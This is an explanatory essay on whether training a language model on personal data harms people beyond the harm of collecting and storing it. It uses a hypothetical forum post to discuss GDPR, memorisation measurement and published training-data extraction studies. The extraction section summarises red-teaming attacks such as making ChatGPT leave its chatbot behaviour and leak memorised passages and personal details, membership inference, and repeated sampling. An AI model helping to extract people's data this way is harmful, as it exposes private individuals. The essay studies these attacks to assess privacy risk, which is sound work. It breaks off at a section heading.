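# Is training a model on personal data a distinct harm from collecting it?

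## The stages personal data passes through, and what would make one a separate harm

A company that builds a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gathers text from websites, books and often its own services. That text includes names, addresses, opinions and medical histories. Privacy law developed around collecting and storing such information. Training is a further step, in which a program adjusts the model until it predicts the text well. Lawyers, regulators and philosophers disagree about whether training does anything to the people in the data that collecting and storing had not already done.

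The disagreement has reached lawmakers. In October 2026, EU member states' governments agreed a negotiating position on reforming the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, says the text would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI models on the ground of legitimate interest. Companies using that ground don't need consent, but they must test whether the processing is necessary and weigh their interest against the person's rights. Many developers already rely on it, though whether they may do so is disputed. The clause is not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably not settle its position before February 2027. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems warned that everything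 people have ever typed into a digital system would become fair game for AI companies.

### Maria's post

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the stages. Maria described her diagnosis on a public forum in 2014. The forum's owner, an EU company, has stored the post since, and in 2026 it trains a language model on the forum's archive.

Collection and training are often harder to separate in real cases, because many developers train on text that they scraped, meaning that an automated program copied it from other people's websites. These developers collect and train as parts of one project, so it is hard to tell which of the two acts a complaint is about. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data protection authorities agree common positions, calls scraped data third-party data in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), and calls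 data that a company collected from the people themselves first-party data. Maria's post is first-party data, and twelve years passed between its collection and the training.

### What counts as personal data, and as processing

The GDPR's opening chapter, *General provisions*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In practice, a natural person means a living human being. Someone can be identified indirectly, through an online identifier, a location or facts about their health or social identity. Even if Maria wrote under a pseudonym, her post is personal data if someone could reasonably work out who she is. This definition looks likely to outlast the reform, since White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed to keep it.

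Her diagnosis is also health data, which the GDPR forbids companies to process outside a short list of exceptions. One exception covers information the person has made public. The EDPB points out that the EU's Court of Justice reads this exception strictly. It matters whether the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information available to the general public, and the fact that anyone can open the page is not enough to show that.

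The GDPR defines processing broadly, as any operation on personal data. The examples in *General provisions* include collection, storage, alteration, use, disclosure and erasure. Maria's post is older than the GDPR, but storage counts as processing, so the regulation has applied to the post since taking effect in 2018. The controller is the party that decides why and how the data is processed, in this case the forum's owner.

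Training on personal data is also processing. *Designing and Developing AI Technologies*, a course chapter for data protection professionals, treats training like any other handling of personal data by an organisation. A second course chapter, *Personal data management in AI systems in practice*, adds that a company which already holds the data still needs a legal basis for reusing it in machine learning. Purpose limitation, the rule against using data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, determines whether the purpose for which data was collected in 2014 can cover training in 2026.

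None of this shows that training is a separate harm. Deleting Maria's post would also be processing, and hardly anyone would say this harms her. The legal category is too broad to distinguish harmless operations from harmful ones.

### Four stages

There is no single official way to divide the life of personal data into stages. The EDPB uses two phases, development and deployment, and puts collection, preparation and training together in development. Its ChatGPT taskforce used five stages, which Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* lists as collection, pre-processing, training, prompts and output, and training on prompts. The useful division for this question is collection, storage, training and use of the trained model. Storage needs its own stage because any effect of training has to be identified by comparison with storage alone.

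**Collection.** When Maria submits her post, her browser sends the text to the forum's server, which stores it in a database with her username and the time. The company now holds data it did not hold before.

**Storage.** The post is now a readable record at a known place in the database. The database's owner can find it, show it to Maria, correct it or delete it, and can do the same with backup copies, though with more effort. Storage doesn't change the text, but the consequences of keeping it can change as circumstances change. In a law-journal article on generative AI, Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig imagine a woman who tells an online support group that her mental health condition is connected with a legal abortion. Months later the procedure becomes illegal, which makes the same stored words much more dangerous to her.

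**Training.** Before training a model, the owner has to assemble a corpus, the data from which the model will learn. Staff copy the archive, remove duplicates and spam, and may strip out identifying details. *Personal data management in AI systems in practice* describes the usual methods for this, such as using software to black out names in running text or replace an exact salary with a range. These methods have limits, because a birth date, a postcode and a gender may together identify one person even if none of them does alone. A post about a rare illness in a small town may identify Maria without her name.

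Language models are trained to predict the next word. Duffourc and colleagues illustrate this with the simplest version, a program that looks only at the previous word. Given "How", it proposes "are", because that pair is common in the text it learned from. Large language models take in far longer stretches of text and contain hundreds of billions of parameters. Most of these parameters are weights, which are numbers attached to the connections between the model's units. The weights determine what the model outputs for a given input.

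When the training program reaches Maria's post, it feeds the model the opening words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word Maria actually wrote. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.7 when p is 1/2 and about 4.6 when p is 1/100. For each weight, the program calculates which direction of change would reduce the error and moves the weight a very small step that way. It repeats this across the post and the corpus, usually combining the corrections from many records into a single step.

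Training leaves the post in the database and gives the company a file of weights as well. The post's presence in the corpus can change the values of those weights but not their number. The file has no row for Maria that an engineer could open or delete. The EDPB says that personal data may nevertheless remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects, and that someone may be able to extract it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) says the result is awkward to classify and is not storage in the database sense, because nobody can inspect or remove the item separately. Research on memorisation examines how far a single post leaves such a trace. A model has memorised a record when its behaviour on that record depends on the record having been in the corpus.

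**Use of the trained model.** When a stranger types a question, the model computes an answer one word at a time from the question and its weights, ordinarily without going back to the corpus. The company may keep the weights on its own servers and offer only a chat window, or it may publish them for download, after which it cannot recall the copies. Some developers also keep what people type and train the next model on it, which starts the cycle again. A chatbot's "memory" feature works differently. As KC and colleagues point out, it stores notes from a user's conversations where the user can view and delete them, which nobody can do with the weights.

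### Interference, harm, risk and wrong

People who ask whether training "does something" to Maria may mean any of four things, and an answer to one may not address the others.

In European human-rights law, an *interference* is an act that intrudes on a protected right and therefore needs justification, whether or not it causes damage. An interference is lawful if its justification is good enough. Courts have had to decide when one stage of data handling counts as a separate interference from the stage before it.

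A *harm* leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, so whether training is a separate harm depends largely on what we compare it with. Suppose an employer learns of Maria's diagnosis from the model and turns her down for a job. She is worse off than if she had never posted. But training is a separate harm only if she is also worse off than if the owner had kept storing the post and done nothing more. If the employer would have found the old page with a search engine anyway, the training has not made her worse off.

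A *risk of harm* is a chance that someone will end up worse off. A model that could reproduce Maria's post, but has never done so, puts her at risk without yet harming her, unless being at risk already counts as being worse off. KC and colleagues describe two ways to read such a case. In the first, the company needs a lawful basis for memorisation itself, whatever happens afterwards. In the second, the model is like a database that nobody has yet broken into, and the company's duty is to keep the chance of a leak low. They take a position between the two, arguing that memorisation requires legal justification and becomes more serious as the information becomes accessible outside its original setting.

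A *wrong* violates a claim that a person has on others, and it need not cause harm. A neighbour who opens Maria's letters, reads them, reseals them and tells no one has wronged her, even though her life goes exactly as it would have otherwise. Harm can also occur without a wrong. A baker who loses customers to better bread across the street is worse off, but no one has wronged the baker.

The law also separates some of these ideas. Article 82 of the GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679) lets people claim compensation when an infringement has caused them "material or non-material damage", so the infringement alone does not count as damage. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024) also distinguishes privacy from data protection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists them as two rights, and data protection rules can limit what a company does with personal data even where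 nobody thinks that privacy has suffered. So a regulator who finds that the forum's owner trained a model without a legal basis has established a breach, but not whether Maria is worse off. The owner also cannot rebut a charge of interference by showing that no one was harmed.

### Four questions

Training can happen without any new collection. In 2026 Maria hands over nothing, and the owner learns nothing about her that it did not already hold. If training always required new collection, its effects could not be separated from those of collection. The EDPB counts the collection of training data as part of developing a model, and copying the archive into a corpus might be described that way. Here, though, collection means obtaining something further from or about the person. If the owner trains a model without doing that, training is at least a distinct act, but that does not by itself make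 it a distinct harm.

Whether training leaves Maria more exposed than storage alone did depends on whether the post is still public. If the page is still online, anyone who searches for it can read it, and the model may add little exposure. If the owner took the page down years ago and kept only the database record, a model that can repeat the post gives strangers access to it again.

Deleting a stored post does not change a model already trained on it. Suppose Maria asks the owner to erase her post in 2027, and the owner removes it from the database and the backups. The model's weights keep the values they reached in 2026. *Personal data management in AI systems in practice* warns that withdrawing consent does not by itself remove a person's data from a complex model. This leaves open whether the weights retain a trace of Maria in particular or only what the model would have learned from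 thousands of other patients.

Whether training wrongs Maria even if it never leaves her worse off depends on what she is entitled to, so measuring leakage cannot settle it. People have sharply different intuitions about public posts. Duffourc and colleagues report the view that anything people publish online is free for anyone to use. As a counterexample, they describe a Reddit user who seeks support by writing about depression in a group for people in one city, and who would hardly expect the post to end up in a training set.

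### Two answers

One view is that training is just another use of data already taken. The company that owns the forum has had Maria's post since 2014. It could always search the post, count its words and draw statistics from it, and a model is an elaborate set of statistics. On this view, any intrusion happened when the company acquired the post and chose to keep it. If the model later outputs her diagnosis, the harm is that disclosure, and training was only a step toward it.

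The opposing answer is that training is a new and lasting act. In 2026 the owner uses Maria's account of her illness to shape a product that produces text for strangers, that others may copy, and that will outlast the post. Keeping the post involved none of this, so the owner needs a new justification, and Maria may object to the training even if she does not object to the twelve years of storage.

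## How training leaves traces of a record in a model's weights

Whether training on a post has a lasting effect or is only another use of stored data depends partly on what the post leaves in the model's weights. Researchers can measure this, and it varies enormously from one record to the next.

### One training step on Maria's post

The training program first cuts the post into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, while the name of a rare disease may take several. Suppose Maria wrote "I was diagnosed with lupus". At each position the model predicts the next token, and the program averages the errors, −log p, into a single error L. It then changes each weight w by this rule:

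new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The term ∂L/∂w is the slope, which is how fast the error rises as the weight w increases. The learning rate η is a small number the developers choose. When the slope is negative, the rule raises the weight, because doing so lowers the error.

A toy model has one weight, w, and only two possible next tokens, "lupus" and "asthma". It gives "lupus" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If w is −2, p is 0.119 and the error is 2.13. The slope of the error is p − 1, which is −0.881. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step moves w to −1.912, which raises the probability of Maria's word, "lupus", to 0.129 and lowers the error to 2.05.

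Suppose the same step also includes a post by a second person, who wrote "I was diagnosed with asthma". His post has a slope of 0.119, which pushes the weight the other way. The average slope is −0.381, so the weight moves to −1.962. Someone who finds −1.962 in the file can't tell that two people contributed to it, let alone what either of them wrote.

Real training steps combine far more text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models on batches of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. A 100-token post is about 1/21,000 of such a batch, and their shorter training runs took 48,000 steps. Developers also refine the rule for adjusting weights, for example by scaling each weight's change based on its recent slopes.

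*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide the effect of one such refined step among its causes. The change in the error on Maria's post is the sum of contributions from every record in the batch, the momentum of earlier steps and a routine shrinking of the weights. Each contribution depends on how far it moves the weights, how sensitive the error on her post is to changes in the weights, and how closely the direction of the movement aligns with the direction in which that error changes fastest. Other people's posts can therefore reinforce the change that Maria's post made, leave it unchanged or overwrite it.

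Training on her post slightly changes a vast number of weights. Each of those weights is also changed by other records and helps produce unrelated text, so none belongs to her post alone. Drawing on earlier experiments, *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes the memory of a full paragraph as spread over many triggers and entangled with the model's general abilities. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports an attempt to separate the two by letting repeated text change only one set of the model's units and all other text only another. The resulting model performed worse than an ordinary one, and removing the units reserved for repeated text damaged it further. The traces are uneven, though. Eichin and colleagues found the lower layers of the network most involved, and they could suppress memorised passages by intervening on a small set of influential weights.

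### Comparing models trained with and without the post

Since nobody can read Maria's trace off the weights, researchers look for it in the model's behaviour. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a record x as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

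They measure performance as the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct.

Suppose Maria's post has 100 tokens. Two models trained with it guess 72 and 68 of them correctly, and two trained without it guess 46 and 44. The average accuracies are 0.70 and 0.45, so the post's memorisation score is the difference, 0.25. The models trained without her post still guess 45 tokens on average because they learned ordinary English and common medical phrasing from other people's writing. Only the other 25 correct guesses depend on training with her post. For the forum's standard welcome message, the average accuracy might be 0.96 with the message and 0.95 without it. Its memorisation score would then be 0.01, even though any of these models could reproduce it almost perfectly.

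Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models therefore trained on any given document, and the other 300 did not. A document's score is how much more accurately the first group predicted its text than the second. In a collection of news pages, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended Texas student 0.28, and template-generated notices about stock options 0.04. Documents with unusual formats or mixed languages tended to score highest. The models went through their data 60 times, far more often than is usual for large models, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute scores.

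Repetition can make this measure misleading. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). If ten forum members quoted Maria's post in full, leaving out one copy would change little, because the models would still learn the text from the others. Each copy would score low even if the model could reproduce the post word for word. The comparison has to leave out every copy to measure the trace of Maria's information.

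Retraining a model without each record in turn is also too expensive, so researchers exclude whole subsets at once (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*). Maria has no practical way to learn her own score in a commercial model.

### Why rare cases can require memorisation

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorisation is only partly a defect that better engineering can remove. The argument concerns programs that assign labels, such as "bird", to examples such as photographs. Each label covers many smaller groups, such as different species seen from different angles. A few of these groups are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Many groups will therefore appear exactly once in a dataset.

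Some of those single examples come from groups that make up about 1/n of all cases. More cases like them will turn up later, so memorising their labels improves accuracy. Others come from groups so rare that memorising them gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of group. A program that doesn't memorise single examples will do badly on the rare groups that do come up again, so to be as accurate as possible, it has to memorise both kinds.

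Feldman gives a case in which 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 groups, and the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. A program that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15% with ten labels.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. About 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The gap is modest, but the memorised set included mislabelled and odd images, whose removal might have been expected to improve accuracy.

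In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) extended the argument from labels to the rest of a record's contents. They proved that in certain simplified tasks, one of them modelled on predicting the next word, every sufficiently accurate program must encode nearly all the information in a large share of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. If Maria's post is the only one about her illness, the training data don't show whether her joint pain or her street is part of the pattern, so retaining both can make the program more accurate.

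The proof assumes that the groups are independent of one another, which is not true of language. It concerns how much information the model contains, not whether anyone could extract it efficiently. The amount of record-specific information a model needs also falls as more examples become available.

People with unusual histories are the most likely to be the only example of their kind in the training data, and so the most likely to be memorised in detail. Yet Feldman also shows that limiting memorisation, for instance through differential privacy, can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. The next patient with Maria's illness may get better answers because the model memorised Maria's post. But these results show only that memorisation is necessary for near-optimal accuracy. The forum's owner could accept a less accurate model, or look for more patients willing to contribute,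 so these results don't determine whether the owner may use Maria's post.

### How much a model can hold

A model has limited room for records. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the limit by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no general pattern, so a model can get better at predicting them only by storing something about them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token, or 704 bits per string. To measure how much a model had stored, the researchers calculated how many bits they would need to write down the strings with the trained model's help, and subtracted this from the total bits in the strings. As they added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

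Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Applying their estimate to it gives:

- 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes
- 28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

Maria's 100 tokens would get about 0.2 bits, less than the one bit needed to store the answer to a yes-or-no question. This seems to support the view that a model is only an elaborate set of statistics.

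The figure of 3.6 is uncertain because the random-string models had at most about 20 million parameters, and the calculation applies the result to a model hundreds of times larger. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of published estimates at 2 to 4 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 in an experiment with random labels. A lower figure would make the average even smaller. Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated real text. Once the corpus was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. The low average is therefore a reasonable guide for a typical, unrepeated passage.

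The average capacity per token is a poor guide to how much a model stores of any particular person's record, because models don't divide their capacity equally among tokens. If storing Maria's post in full takes 300 bits beyond what the model knows about language in general, a capacity of 28.8 billion bits could hold 96 million posts of that size. The corpus has room for 150 billion passages of 100 tokens, so a model with the same average could store about one passage in 1,600 completely and nothing specific about the rest.

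Repetition strongly affects which passages a model memorises. Xiong and colleagues report that models trained on text containing duplicates generated about ten times as much memorised text as models trained on de-duplicated text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that models can also memorise a passage by combining overlapping or slightly altered versions of it. Replies that quote a forum post could therefore make a model more likely to memorise the post.

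Models can also memorize rare text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) traced long passages that the language model Comma had copied from its training data without any prompt. The first 50 tokens occurred at least 100 times in the data for 40% of these passages, but only once for 18%.

Eichin and colleagues suggest how a model can memorise both passages it sees often and passages it sees only a few times. They studied passages that models in the open Pythia family could continue word for word. For passages with more than five copies in the corpus, updates from other text tended to push the weights away from the memorised solution, so the model needed repeated exposure to restore it. For memorised passages with five copies or fewer, other updates ran on average at right angles to the memorised solution and left it largely intact. The result comes from simulated training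 steps on 32 passages per group, so the mechanism is plausible but not settled.

Traces are also uneven within a single record. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) compared models with reference models that had seen less of the text in question. The top tenth of token positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the trained models' advantage. In a post like Maria's, a few words could account for most of the trace, though a large advantage at one position may also reflect ordinary learning.

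### The Hubble experiments

Much of this evidence comes from small models or from corpora whose contents the researchers did not control. Wei and colleagues designed the Hubble models to avoid both problems. Each pair has a standard model, trained on filtered web text, and a "perturbed" model, trained on the same text with extra documents inserted. The eight main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

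The inserted documents included two sets of biographies. The team generated one set from a template, giving each fictional person a name, nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and unique identifier. The other set came from real European Court of Human Rights judgments, whose opening sentences describe the person bringing the case. The team also inserted chats in which paid participants had played assigned characters, and gave one speaker in each chat a random username. The remaining insertions were passages from books and Wikipedia articles, sentences from pairs of paraphrases, and test questions.

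The researchers randomly assigned each document to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer possible counts for the smaller sets. For the main models, they scattered the copies throughout training. The copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Before training, they deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions, so that the counts would be accurate.

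One of their tests was membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training corpus. The simplest form treats low error on a text as a sign that the model was trained on it. For models trained on 500 billion tokens, the table shows the probability that this test rates a fictional biography the team inserted as more likely to have been in the corpus than one the team left out. Guessing would give 0.50.

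| Copies inserted | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, perturbed | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 billion parameters, perturbed | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion parameters, standard | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The standard model never received the biographies, so its scores stay close to 0.50. In the perturbed models, this test could barely detect the trace left by one copy. With 64 copies, detection was perfect in the larger model and nearly perfect in the smaller one. The larger model also needed fewer copies to reach any given level of detection. A score near 0.50 doesn't prove that there is no trace. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on memorisation, and the larger model scored 0.57 on a more sensitive test of biographies with one copy in the training data.

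**Corpus size.** With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when the corpus was 500 billion tokens than when it was 100 billion, in nearly every test. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus. That would weaken the trace of Maria's post, but the model's owner would have to train on five times as much text, and other people with the same complaint probably wrote much of it.

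To test the effect of timing, the team trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens and inserted the documents only during one half or one quarter of training. The finished model showed no memorisation of documents inserted in the first quarter, but when they were inserted in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained with the same documents spread throughout. In versions saved during training, memorisation of passages with 256 copies rose during the insertions, peaked when they stopped and then decayed.

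These results suggest that the forum's owner largely determines how strong a trace Maria's post leaves, by choosing the model's size, how many quoted copies stay in the corpus and when the program reaches them. Storing the post since 2014 did not settle any of these. An owner with a modest archive may well fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller corpus. Hubble did not test fine-tuning, but it would put Maria's post in a small corpus at the very end of training, and Hubble found stronger memorisation under both conditions.

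It is still hard to predict whether a model will memorise a particular post. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that passages memorised in fine-tuning usually shared more wording with the rest of the data than similar passages the model did not memorise. The one exception was a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, which is the kind of personal writing most relevant here.

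A model can memorise one fact about a person but not another from the same document. Hubble models trained on many copies of a biography could often produce the person's email address from little more than their name. They could complete the person's unique identifier when given all the preceding text, but not when given only the name.

The trace also includes facts learned across different wordings, not just a stored string of words. The team trained versions of the models on paraphrases of the fictional biographies. When the researchers supplied everything except one fact, the 8-billion-parameter version trained on paraphrases picked out the missing fact with 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the version trained on exact copies. When they supplied only the name, and the biography had appeared many times, the version trained on paraphrases did better. If Maria told her story in several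 threads in different words, removing exact duplicates would not remove the repetition.

The team used the chats to test whether a model could link a person to facts it had never seen written as a profile. They put the chats in the training data but left out the descriptions of the characters that the participants were playing. Given a username, the models chose the right description from ten at close to the 10% rate expected by chance. Given a description, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens did best on chats with 64 copies, choosing the right username from ten in 34% of cases.

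## What has been extracted from trained models

A trace in the weights exposes Maria only if someone can use the model to learn something about her. Researchers have several tests for this, which differ in what the tester has to know beforehand and in what a positive result proves.

| Test | What the tester starts with | What a positive result proves |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction | A prompt, often the opening words of the record | The model can output the record's own text |
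| Probabilistic extraction | A prompt and the text to look for | How likely the text is to appear in a given number of attempts |
| Association | A name, a true fact and some false alternatives | The model links the name more strongly to the true fact than to the false ones |
| Membership inference | The record itself or a close copy | The record was probably in the corpus |

Extraction could show Maria's own words to a stranger. An association test could show that a model links her name with lupus, but the link might come from a newspaper interview rather than her post. Membership inference reveals no new text, because the tester already has it, but it can still be damaging if people don't want others to know they appear in the corpus.

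### Early results

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages linked from Reddit, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 600,000 samples of text, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, and checked them against web searches and, with OpenAI's help, the training data. The model had memorised 604 of them. Of these 604, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals.

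Some of the extracted text came from pages that had since disappeared from the web. GPT-2 also spliced memorised texts together. One output described a real murder but named a victim of an unrelated nightclub shooting as the killer.

One extracted passage contained the usernames of six people whose chat appeared in a single training document. This does not establish that a model can memorize something posted only once, because a text can occur many times within one document. Carlini and colleagues tested links that were repeated different numbers of times on one page. The largest GPT-2 model produced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times, but none of the listed links that occurred 17 times or fewer. GPT-2 also went through its corpus about 12 times, so it processed even a unique text repeatedly.

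Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). ChatGPT had seemed far safer than earlier models because only 0.02% of its output in a baseline test belonged to long passages copied from known web text. They found a way to make it stop producing chatbot-style responses, which raised that rate about 150-fold. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in fees. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal details.

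The attack was specific to that version of ChatGPT, and the researchers gave OpenAI time to respond before publishing. The result still shows that a failed extraction attempt can be misleading. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 passages they had already extracted and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, so a tester using only that method would have missed nearly all of them.

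### The chance of extraction in many attempts

In the standard test for verbatim extraction, the tester gives the model 50 tokens from a training record and checks whether the next 50 tokens it generates match the original. The model is set to choose the most probable token at every step, so each prompt has only one possible output. Chat products usually choose at random among several probable tokens, so the same question can produce different answers.

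Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate the chance that the text appears at least once in n attempts. If q is its chance of appearing in one attempt, then:

chance in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^n

In one example, the standard test misses a passage because one of the original tokens is only the model's second choice. When the model samples each token instead of always taking its first choice, it produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time. An attacker would need about six attempts on average to extract it, and 14 attempts would give a more than 90% chance of success. Repeated attempts are especially useful for finding something like a phone number, because the attacker can check each result by calling it.

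The researchers applied both tests to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, using Pythia models that had been trained on them. The standard test extracted 1.3% of the emails from a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from one with 12 billion. With unlimited attempts, the shares rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. Phone numbers that occurred more often in the corpus were easier to extract. To get these results, an attacker would need the 50 tokens before the missing part, which a stranger looking for Maria's diagnosis would probably lack.

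A match between a model's output and a known text proves memorisation only if the model would not have produced that text without training on it. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and treats success as a sign of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used this method to make Llama 2 output a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

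Their remedy is to run the same test on comparable text that the model has never seen. Suppose a tester has Maria's post and 999 similar posts from after the training date. The tester calculates how probable the model makes each one, and then:

p-value = (1 + number of unseen posts at least as probable as Maria's) ÷ 1,000

If no unseen post is as probable as Maria's, the p-value is 0.001. A tester who claims memorisation only when the p-value is 0.01 or below will wrongly flag at most 1% of comparable posts that were never in the corpus. This holds only if the comparison posts are similar to Maria's and were not in the model's training data. Even if the p-value is high, the model may have memorised the post, and another prompt might reveal it.

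Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced the last ten tokens of 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, but also of 1.84% of passages that were not in its training data. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives. For 50-token endings, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* gives their figures as 0.74% and 0.02%, so long matches are much better evidence of memorization.

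Personal facts are usually short, so it can be hard to tell whether a model has memorized them. If a model completes a sentence about Maria with "lupus", the word may just be a likely guess for someone with joint pain. Reproducing her full paragraph would be much stronger evidence of memorization, but a stranger can learn her diagnosis from the single word.

A passage can also be memorised but practically impossible to extract. For books tested on Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token ending counted as memorised if its probability exceeded a threshold between 10^−27 and 10^−21, depending on the book. An ending with a probability of 10^−20 would count as memorised for any of these books, but someone making a billion attempts per second would wait about 3,000 years, on average, to see it. Cooper and colleagues now reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that counts as memorised and is also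 almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

### Why whole books can come out

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers are known to have used. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because a model that gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% produces the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time.

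Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* book when given only the first few words of the first chapter.

This disproves the claim that a model can contain only general statistics, but it is weak evidence about a post published once. Popular novels probably occur many times in a web corpus, through pirated copies, excerpts and quotations. A book also provides far more chances to find a match, since *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages to test, while a 100-token post yields only one. The less famous books are closer to Maria's case, though even they may exist in several copies, and for most of them the tests extracted little or nothing.

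### What a model can leak and what it tends to leak

An attack measures what training text a model can reproduce when someone tries to extract it, while a model's tendency to leak is how often it reproduces such text when nobody is trying. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* measured both in three models whose training data is public: Comma, a version of Comma trained further on mainly Danish text, and OLMo 3 32B. It compared 10,000 outputs per setting with the training data and counted those containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from it. The table gives the range across the models and corpora.

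| Prompt | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| New sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

When people type ordinary sentences, these models copy long passages much less often than under attack. But when given no prompt, they often copied at least as much as under attack. OLMo 3 had the highest unprompted rate, 41.4%, compared with 9.0% when the researchers supplied the opening of a training document.

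The researchers summarise the comparison by dividing the rate without an attack by the sum of both rates. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, this is 41.4 ÷ (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. A score above 0.5 means that an attack-based test alone would understate how much the model copies. Two models with the same score can copy very different amounts, so readers also need the two rates to interpret it.

Most of the text the models copied without a prompt was harmless. In a sample of 100 long matches from OLMo 3, 72 were coding exercises or other code, and Comma mostly copied licences, code and web page templates. But 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long passage that occurred only once in its corpus. The study did not establish how many of these passages were about people.

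An attacker who knows how a document begins is also unlikely to get the rest of it. The models correctly continued the document for 50 tokens in only 1.0–2.2% of cases, and most of the long copied passages came from other documents. Someone who tries to extract Maria's post may therefore get another person's text. Her text may also appear in an unrelated answer, and people who see it there may not know that it is hers.

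All three are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. That training could raise or lower the tendency to leak. In 2023, ChatGPT had a low tendency to leak but a large capacity to do so, so a developer who reports that users rarely see copied text has addressed only part of Maria's concern. The tendency also matters to her, because people can receive her text by accident, without skill or bad intent.

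### Facts attached to a name

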